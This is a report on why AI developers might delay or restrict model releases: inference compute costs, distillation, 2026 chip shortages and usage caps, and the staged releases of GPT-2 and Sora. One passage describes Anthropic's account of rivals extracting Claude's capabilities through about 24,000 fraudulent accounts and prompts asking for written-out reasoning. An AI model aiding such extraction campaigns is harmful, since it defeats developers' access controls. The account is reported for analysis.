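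The DeepMind researchers looked for the combination of model size and training data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Their answer is usually summarised as about 20 training tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the loss and looked for the combination that minimises the total compute for training and serving. This total is 6ND plus 2N times the number of tokens served, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A smaller model needs less compute for each served token but must be trained on more data to reach the same loss.

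One of the paper's examples is a model with 13 billion parameters that will process 2 trillion tokens for users. Serving it takes 5.2 × 10²² operations, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs only 2.8 × 10²² for the same work. Training the smaller model for longer adds about 0.7 × 10²² operations, so the net saving is 17% of the total compute for training and serving. The saving grows with use. For a model with 30 billion parameters that will process 10 trillion tokens, the best replacement has 13.6 billion parameters, is trained on 2.84 times as much data and saves 28%.

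The case for small models is stronger when measured in money instead of operations. At 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter model trained according to the Chinchilla rule needs only 1.3% more operations than the equally good model that needs the fewest, but Sardana and colleagues estimate that it costs 36% more than the cheapest one. They assumed that chips achieve 1% of their peak arithmetic rate when generating text. The cost difference would be smaller at the higher rates that large batches now allow.

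Researchers trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters to check whether small models keep improving when trained on very large amounts of data. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at up to 1,000 for the others. But it fell more slowly than formulas fitted to shorter runs predicted, and even the largest of these models was very small by current standards. Developers have nevertheless moved towards training small models on more data. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

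The calculation requires the developer to forecast demand before training begins. If a model is far more popular than expected, it will be too large for the amount of use it gets. A developer might also build a very large model without planning to serve it to everyone, for example to sell to a few customers at a high price or to use in its own research.

### Large models kept as teachers

The supply of good training data limits how far a developer can shrink a model and lengthen its training. Sardana and colleagues assume that data is plentiful, while Ord argues that a shortage of high-quality text has held models back. A developer can get around this limit by having a large model write training examples for a smaller one.

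This kind of distillation can save far more compute than it uses. If a teacher has a trillion active parameters and a student has 100 billion, the teacher needs 2 × 10²⁴ operations to write a trillion tokens of examples, and training the student on them takes another 0.6 × 10²⁴. The student then saves 1.8 × 10¹² operations on every token it serves in the teacher's place, so the savings match the compute used for distillation after about 1.4 trillion tokens. If the developer must also pre-train the student from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, the break-even point rises to about 8 trillion. A popular service could reach either figure quickly, but the calculation holds only if the student's answers are an adequate substitute for the teacher's.

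A large model is also better suited to teaching other models than to serving customers. The developer can generate training examples slowly, in very large batches, when customers leave chips idle. Customers want fast answers at busy times, when chips are most valuable. A developer may therefore have enough chips to use a model as a teacher but too few to sell access to it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes leading laboratories as routinely distilling their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic did not say how many of the larger models were kept off the market. Using a model to train others makes it affordable to withhold that model, but a developer can also sell it. According to reports that Ord cites, OpenAI may have used many runs of o1, which was on sale, to generate training data for o3.

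A model trained to imitate a system that uses more compute can remain much weaker than that system. Ord explains the method using AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. It began with a neural network that suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search procedure called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced stronger play but used much more compute. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and repeated the process. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength with the search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were in the low 3,000s, so the program had reached professional level even without the search.

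Ord wrote in October 2025 that laboratories had not yet been seen to use this repeated cycle successfully on language models. If they did, their internal models could improve substantially without outsiders knowing, because the laboratories would use each costly version mainly to train the next.

### Results that exist only at high spending

More test-time compute can improve a model's answers without changing its weights. Ord interprets earlier work by Epoch AI as showing that ten times more computation per task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. The gains often level off after a few further tenfold increases, and they are largest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

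Improving a system by having it use more computation per task reduces how widely a developer can offer it. If the system needs 100 times as much computation per task as an equally capable pre-trained model, the same chips can run 1% as many copies on the day it is ready. A company that could handle a million tasks at once with the pre-trained model could handle 10,000 with this system, or accept all million and take 100 times as long on each.

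A service can then need far more compute than a demonstration. Suppose a hard problem takes 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary request. Solving 300 such problems would use as much compute as 300,000 ordinary requests, which the rack in the earlier example could answer in about 13 minutes. Solving one such problem a day for each of 10 million people would use as much as 10 billion ordinary requests, which would keep about 290 of those racks busy all day. The actual time and number of racks would be higher, because long reasoning slows the chips.

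Such a result may come from a model the developer already sells with a lower cap on reasoning, rather than from a secret model. Ord notes that OpenAI showed o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and that it charged ten times more for the versions that used the most inference.

High prices per task also limit early use to valuable work. At $10 per million tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens, the answer costs $1, and ten parallel attempts cost $10. A drug company might readily pay that, but someone planning a holiday would not. Ord expects that the first systems to match people at a job could cost more than human labour for a time. They would then be available for demonstrations and safety research before they had much effect on the economy.

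### Copying by rivals

Selling a model may also force the developer to lower its prices later if rivals can use the model's answers to train a competing one. In the rack example, a larger model that earned $2,160 an hour would still be a bad choice if its release reduced future revenue by more than the extra $720.

In the best-documented case, Anthropic in February 2026 accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Resellers spread the traffic across many accounts and mixed it with ordinary requests, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some prompts were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which could then serve as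 training data.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A limited release could have prevented this, at least until someone with access passed on the model's answers.

Distillation of this kind doesn't take much serving capacity. A rack answering 400 ordinary requests per second would get through 16 million in about 11 hours, although coding exchanges are longer and Claude may need much more compute to run. A company short of chips mainly needs to limit total use, but a modest limit would do little to prevent distillation. Preventing it requires controlling who the users are.

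Anthropic's figures come from its own investigation. It competes with the accused companies and favours export controls on chips, which it argues these campaigns undermine. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much capability a rival gained from them. Denain and Wu looked for indirect evidence. They reasoned that a company that learns from others should need fewer experiments, and so should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that expectation, but it falls to about 12% without the company's Hailuo video models, and Denain and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive.

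A rival that uses distillation still needs chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The case for withholding a model to prevent copying also depends on how well other defences work. Anthropic has built systems to detect suspicious traffic, tightened checks on some types of account, and begun work on making its models' answers less useful for training other models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, single out distillation partly because they consider it fixable. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, is less optimistic, because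 rivals can also buy third parties' conversations with a model.

Anthropic continued to sell Claude after discovering the campaigns to copy it, so the risk of copying did not outweigh the revenue from those models. The risk could outweigh the revenue for a model further ahead of the competition, in which case the developer could sell a model distilled from it instead. This would expose the distilled model's abilities to copying, but not everything the original can do.

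Stratechery argues that even a developer that is mainly short of compute has a reason to guard its best model's answers against copying. Cheap open models give other companies a reason to rent chips and run AI themselves. On this argument, if this copying, called distillation, stopped, those companies would want fewer chips, and the leading developers could obtain more at better prices.

### Whether research chips can move to customers

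This assumes that a developer can shift chips from one use to another, which it may not be able to do. A company might set its research compute budget a year ahead and leave customers with whatever remains. More demand would then lead to queues and rate limits, but would not move chips from research to customers.

Much about how laboratories buy compute supports that objection. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that they often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's long commitments with its customers' freedom to leave. Hood likewise described Microsoft's division of chips as a set of long-term decisions.

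The hardware also limits how easily a developer can shift compute between training and serving customers. Training works best with many chips in one data centre, while inference can run at scattered sites, so chips at a small site may serve customers well but be of little use for a large training run. Moving chips from training to inference is easier, but it can delay a run that the company has planned for months.

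Even so, developers do move some chips between uses. A source told Axios that Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs, which suggests that training and serving customers compete for the same capacity within a single day. Research outside the final training runs is probably the most flexible use, since a developer can postpone an experiment more easily than interrupt a run across tens of thousands of chips. Denain and Wu estimate that this research made up between 77% and 90% of research and development compute spending at the three companies they studied.

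Companies also change their plans within a year. OpenAI scaled back its Sora video project and Atlas browser to concentrate chips and staff on its coding agent, Codex, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *TIME*. OpenAI moved these resources between products, so this is weaker evidence that companies shift compute from research to serving customers.

The total supply of chips is not strictly fixed either. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, and spent $5.0 billion on it in a single quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The option to rent caps the opportunity cost of using a rack at the rental price, but only if enough suitable racks are available in time. If the developer in the example could rent another rack for $1,000 an hour, it would not have to take one from the smaller model.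 Selling the larger model at $10 per million tokens would then bring in $440 an hour more than the rent, while selling it at $5 would lose $280 an hour.

A fixed compute plan is most plausible as the reason for a delay of days or weeks, when training runs are under way and new hardware can't arrive. It is less plausible over several months, because a developer can postpone experiments, rent capacity or change its next budget. A company that withholds a model for a year for lack of chips has, in effect, repeatedly chosen to use or buy chips for something else.

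Published accounts do not yet let us test directly how developers choose to divide their compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That total combines research with serving, so it does not show how much of the new capacity went to customers.

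## Evidence of shortage: capacity estimates, company accounts and rationing

During 2026, demand for the leading AI models exceeded what their developers could serve. Anthropic, Google and Moonshot restricted paying customers, and Anthropic rented an entire data centre from a competitor. But most of the world's AI chips were outside the leading laboratories, and a developer that ran short could often get more by paying a high price or waiting for new contracts to take effect.

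### World supply and demand for tokens

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how fast the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could serve Kimi K2.6 by multiplying its per-rack estimate by the number of racks. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these Blackwell-generation chips by the end of 2025, enough to fill about 48,000 racks. Together, they could generate 20 billion output tokens per second on short requests but only 500 million on very long ones.

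Nobody measures world demand directly, so Epoch AI estimated it in several ways. One estimate was based on software engineers, who are among the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including roughly a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI assumed that about 14 million engineers worldwide use AI daily. Together they would need about 200 million output tokens per second if they all used as much as Meta's staff, and about 4 billion if they all used as much as Apple reportedly allows.

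The number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, had been growing about tenfold a year. The capacity of the world's chips was growing only 3.4-fold. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year, and demand would catch up with supply after these intervals:

| Length of prompt | Supply, output tokens per second | If demand starts at 200 million per second | If demand starts at 4 billion per second |
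|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Demand already exceeds supply |

The estimates vary too widely to show whether the world as a whole was short of chips in 2026. Long coding sessions were the most likely to run into a limit.

Actual use was well below the highest demand figure. Exponential View, a technology research group, estimated worldwide use at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. This figure appears to include input tokens. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, output would be under 600 million tokens per second, which the Blackwell chips could have produced for short or medium-length requests.

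Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain. It did not know how large the models in current use were, so the tenfold growth might have come mostly from small ones. Prices had changed, which affects how much people use the models, and developers kept finding ways to get the same quality from smaller models. Epoch AI also assumed that every Blackwell chip serves customers, although developers use many for training and experiments. On the other hand, its supply figure leaves out all other types of chip.

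Supply grew faster for some uses, with capacity for agentic inference up 4.6-fold in a year on Li's later estimate. But demand also grew quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose 3.5-fold in about eight months, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity would have grown 2.8-fold in the same time.

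The gap may have narrowed by autumn. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, while 4.6-fold annual growth in capacity works out to 46% a quarter. But revenue is an awkward measure of demand, because a company that has run out of chips can't sell more. Slower growth could mean that fewer customers were waiting or that Anthropic couldn't serve the customers who were waiting.

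### Who has the chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over time. It had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier and 0.2 GW the year before that. An estimate of 1.4 GW for Anthropic comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

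Newer chips do more work per watt, which makes power an imprecise measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI therefore converts each developer's hardware into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents, median estimate | 90% range |
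|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic probably leave out chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI and Anthropic models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them would add about 25% to each total, all of it serving compute.

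The five medians add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were already running. The five developers therefore had between 38% and 51% of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI judged that the share was probably under half. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open models hosted by other companies, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

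A developer short of chips can therefore try to outbid these other users. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considered Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

Even companies with enough money cannot get more chips immediately, though. Chip owners have contracts with other customers or profitable uses of their own, and new data centres need power and equipment. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, explained that a chip factory can bankrupt its owner if it stands partly idle. Manufacturers therefore hesitate to expand as fast as AI companies ask. Makers of the gas turbines that power data centres have been similarly cautious after a decade of flat sales.

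Some available chips may also be unsuitable for a developer's best model. In *Cut Off*, an essay on access to advanced AI, Leicht expects developers to avoid poorly secured data centres, where someone might steal the weights. A company could then have enough computing power under contract for its older models but not enough in data centres it trusts with a new one.

The leading developers can also take only a limited amount of compute from everyone else. In an example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of world compute and grow a third faster than the world total. They reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry adds chips.

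### What Anthropic paid for more capacity

Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026 partly because it had bought cautiously. Its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Axios reported in April 2026 that Wall Street approved of this restraint. By then, Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. Both belong to xAI, a competing AI developer that is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Colossus 1 had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025.

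The rent was up to $15 billion a year, more than twice the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Renting 300,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, the price Erdil assumed, would cost about $5.3 billion a year. Comparing the rent with that figure exaggerates any premium because the rent also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic was paying well above the usual price.

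According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus gives the terms of its first agreement with Anthropic as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a right to cancel. Forlini reports that Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX, and that by October they were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic had been rationing its subscribers for weeks before the first agreement, while a competitor had an entire data centre to rent out, so the shortage was real at Anthropic but did not affect every developer.

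Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). That was more than 70% above the second quarter's $5.6 billion, while revenue rose by 47%. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic mainly blamed compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals.

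However, the company's expenses also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes the charges and stock-based pay, still fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of short-term compute.

Companies rarely pay extra for chips at short notice unless they expect to lose more by going without, so the accounts are good evidence that Anthropic wanted more compute than it had arranged in advance. They do not show that it needed all of the extra compute to serve customers, because the short-term chips could also have freed other chips for research.

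The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. About $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

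Much of the money is for Anthropic Direct, a plan for data centres dedicated to the company. Anthropic expects the plan to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity. These commitments are evidence of what Anthropic expects to need, but they could do little to relieve a shortage in 2026. Some of the capacity in the company's original filing starts only between 2028 and 2031.

Finding suitable chips that were already installed was a more immediate problem for Anthropic than cash. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' compute.

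### The split between research and customers

A developer's total compute is a poor guide to how many customers it can serve, because research uses much of it. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Heim cited reports that research uses about 60% of compute, but did not name a company.

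If OpenAI still split its compute evenly between serving customers and research at the end of 2025, it was using about 870,000 H100 equivalents for each. It could in principle have served many more people by postponing experiments.

There is less information about Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates Anthropic's research compute from its other compute, but relies on press reports of the company's own projections. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which reproduces Epoch AI's figures, puts Anthropic's total spending for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion on training and inference compute combined.

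In September 2026, Anthropic published estimates that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, and that research led by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track compute allocation. But both percentages are shares of research compute, so they do not show how much compute was left for customers.

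Inference for a developer's own staff makes the split even less clear. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

### Limits on paying customers

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude models reported reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their limits faster during peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding agent Claude Code, had said that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks.

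The peak-hour rule is the clearest sign that these limits were about capacity, because a company trying to prevent misuse or copying would have little reason to be stricter at busy times. Epoch AI interpreted the peak-hour limits, and incentives to use Claude at quieter times, as efforts to manage demand.

Flat-rate subscriptions also contributed to the limits, because heavy users pay no more than light ones. Anthropic could have raised its fees, but Heim told Scientific American that AI companies preferred rate limits so that everybody could still use the product. On that view, Anthropic was short of chips at the price it had chosen. A higher price would have eased the shortage but driven away some customers.

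Anthropic relaxed the limits in May, the month of its first deal with SpaceX. It permanently doubled the five-hour allowance for Claude Code on May 6, according to Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*. A week later, it raised the weekly allowance by 50% as a limited-time offer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). The timing is consistent with Anthropic passing new capacity on to its customers, but doesn't prove that the rented chips led to the higher limits.

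Large business customers also ran into limits. In June 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Google had capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply as much computing capacity as Meta wanted (relayed by Constantin, 2026, in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*). The cap also affected several other Google clients, but Meta was hit particularly hard. Meta, which had been using Gemini to remove harmful content and scams, told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved more of the work to its own model, Muse Spark.

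Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. Even so, Google was renting capacity from SpaceX by mid-2026. The limit on Meta therefore reflected how Google divided its compute among its own products, researchers and cloud customers.

The evidence for why Google put Meta behind other customers is weaker than the evidence in Anthropic's case. Google and Meta both declined to comment, and they compete in AI, so Google may have had other reasons. Anthropic could face similar decisions from its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing AI products. Its registration statement warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs".

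Moonshot gave the most explicit account of a shortage. The Beijing company released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that it stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because demand was nearing its capacity. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote, referring to its AI chips. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to admit new ones in batches as it added hardware.

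Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. American export controls restrict Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, so Moonshot had fewer ways than Anthropic to relieve a shortage by buying more compute. It still started selling the model before rationing it.

### Limits and prices in autumn 2026

Anthropic's limits were looser in the autumn than in March, but they had not disappeared. On August 18, the company extended a temporary weekly allowance for Claude Code, set 50% above the standard, for the fourth time. Vonk notes that it also warned that capacity might be tight in the following weeks. It then announced a permanent weekly allowance 25% above the old standard, starting on September 14. This was a 17% cut from what customers were getting at the time, as Anthropic acknowledged in a statement quoted by Reece (2026).

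At the end of October, Anthropic removed the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to its $200-a-month plan but kept their weekly allowance the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Because the five-hour cap mainly limits bursts of heavy use, removing it suggests that Anthropic had become less worried about sudden demand from these customers, at least once it had verified who they were. The weekly allowance still limited their total use.

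Rental prices for chips also seem to have stayed high. In November, six months after Epoch AI reported the 30% rise in hourly prices, Anthropic said that short-term compute still cost significantly more than long-term compute. Some of that difference would exist in any market, since suppliers usually give discounts to customers who commit for years. But Anthropic was buying enough at the higher price to reduce its margin.

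By contrast, prices for using the models fell, so customers could face a usage cap and a falling price at the same time. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. A company with more demand than it can serve would ordinarily raise its prices, but Anthropic may have cut them because competitors were doing so or because the new versions cost less to run.

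More hardware was on its way. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. That was more computing power than OpenAI was estimated to be using in total at the end of 2025.

### Whether a shortage could keep a model off the market

By the earlier per-rack calculation, running a million agents at once on the illustrative 10-trillion-parameter model would take about 210,000 Blackwell chips. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s in arithmetic speed, so the total is about 525,000 H100 equivalents. That would have been 60% of OpenAI's estimated serving compute at the end of 2025. It would have been nearly 90% of Anthropic's if Anthropic also used half of its chips to serve customers, which is only a guess.

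Either company would have had to take most of its existing products off its servers to offer such a model on that scale. But with 100,000 agents, the shares would fall to 6% and 9%. These percentages are rough, because older chips would run such a large model much less efficiently than Blackwell chips. Still, the calculation suggests that a shortage could easily prevent unlimited access to a very large model, but would be a weaker reason for offering no access at all.

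In the 2026 cases, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot all restricted models that were already on sale. They capped use, gave some customers priority over others, or stopped accepting new ones. These cases show that scarcity affected the terms on which people could use AI, but none is an example of a developer withholding a finished model for lack of chips.

Anyone who says a developer withheld a particular model because of a shortage therefore has to explain why it did not use these milder measures. The developer might have expected a usable allowance to cost more than customers would pay, or a tiny allowance to anger them.

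A shortage can still influence a decision that a developer makes mainly for safety. Leicht argues that limited compute, security concerns and government involvement reinforce one another. One reason is that new users are worth less to a company that has no spare chips to serve them. If a few hundred vetted organisations would buy all the capacity a company has for a model, the company gives up little immediate revenue by excluding everyone else.

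Leicht also expects cheaper inference to do little for people who need the newest model. Efficiency gains may make this year's best model cheap to run next year, but by then its successor may cost even more. If so, more data centres would relieve the shortage for most uses of AI, but the strongest models would remain scarce.

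## Early cases of models shown before release, 2019 to 2025

Between 2019 and 2025, OpenAI showed or described several models before most people could use them, and its reasons for waiting changed. It held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, gave three reasons for delaying Sora, and blamed a lack of chips for the slow rollout of GPT-4.5. Outsiders can compare these reasons with what changed before each release, such as new evidence about misuse, a faster version of the model or a delivery of chips. These cases all come from OpenAI, and other developers may have behaved differently.

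### GPT-2: a delay without a chip shortage

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It withheld the rest, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). The company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI did not adopt the plan it called "staged release" until May, when it published the second version.

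The larger versions followed over the next six months, while Cornell University researchers surveyed how credible people found their output:

| Release date | Parameters | Average credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not given |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Cornell was one of four outside partners that studied GPT-2 during the delay. Partners either signed a non-commercial agreement to obtain the model or generated text through a secure interface (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). In Cornell's first test, researchers had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* story and picked the most readable results. Readers found text from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and text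 from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, close to their rating of real articles.

The scores in the table come from a later test that used an automated process instead of hand-picking the best samples. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the one before it, and OpenAI said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that this made it more inclined to publish.

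Less reassuringly, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could produce white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda after being fine-tuned on material from each ideology. An existing detector, GROVER, caught only a small percentage of this text. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one account could be grounds for suspicion.

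OpenAI's own tests also showed that output from larger models was harder to detect. A simple classifier recognised unrestricted output from the smallest version of GPT-2 with 88% accuracy, but from the largest with only 74%. A better detector, built on another language model, reached about 95%. OpenAI estimated in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99%.

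The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy matters because most text online comes from people. If 1 in 100 posts is synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would flag 95 of the 100 synthetic posts in a sample of 10,000, but also 495 posts that people wrote. About five in six of the flagged posts would therefore be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would wrongly flag only about 10.

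OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code to do it. The people discussing misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring would probably miss state-backed groups.

Meanwhile, withholding the model was becoming less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided against publishing a copy after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, other organisations had released larger language models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

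Some AI researchers considered the original decision a sensible precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake news generator GROVER, argued that releasing large models would help people defend against them. OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and recommended combining staged release with partnerships. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the delay worked, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to be of much use to anyone.

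Fear of misuse is still the best explanation for OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2. The company may have welcomed the publicity, but it also spent months negotiating with partners and studying detection, and it linked its decisions to their findings. Serving capacity was not a factor, because people ran the model themselves. This makes GPT-2 a useful comparison for later models that OpenAI had to run itself.

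### Sora: three reasons for a ten-month delay

Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video model, was also open to misuse, but it was far more expensive to run. OpenAI published sample clips on February 15, 2024, and gave the model to some artists and filmmakers and to red teamers, specialists who look for ways to make a system do harm. OpenAI said in *Sora* that it would take several safety steps before offering the model in a product, including building a tool to recognise the model's videos. It gave no release date and did not mention what the model cost to run.

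In October, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked OpenAI's executives whether safety or the computation needed for each video was delaying Sora's release. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, replied that the company needed to perfect the model, get "safety/impersonation/other things right", and "scale compute", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while* (2024).

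The original version reportedly took more than 10 minutes to make a one-minute clip, according to a TechCrunch article reposted by Awesome Capital (2024). At that speed, a set of chips making one clip at a time could produce at most 144 a day.

OpenAI released a faster version, Sora Turbo, to paying ChatGPT subscribers on December 9. The terms suggest that both compute and safety had mattered. Subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month, and Pro subscribers could make ten times as many. In *Sora is here* (2024), OpenAI said it was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone. It also added visible watermarks and restricted uploads of pictures of people while it improved its defences against deepfakes.

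Quality seems to have been less of an obstacle, since OpenAI released the model while admitting that it "often generates unrealistic physics". Weil did not say which of the three problems took longest to solve, and the release does not show this either, because OpenAI introduced the faster model and the new safeguards together.

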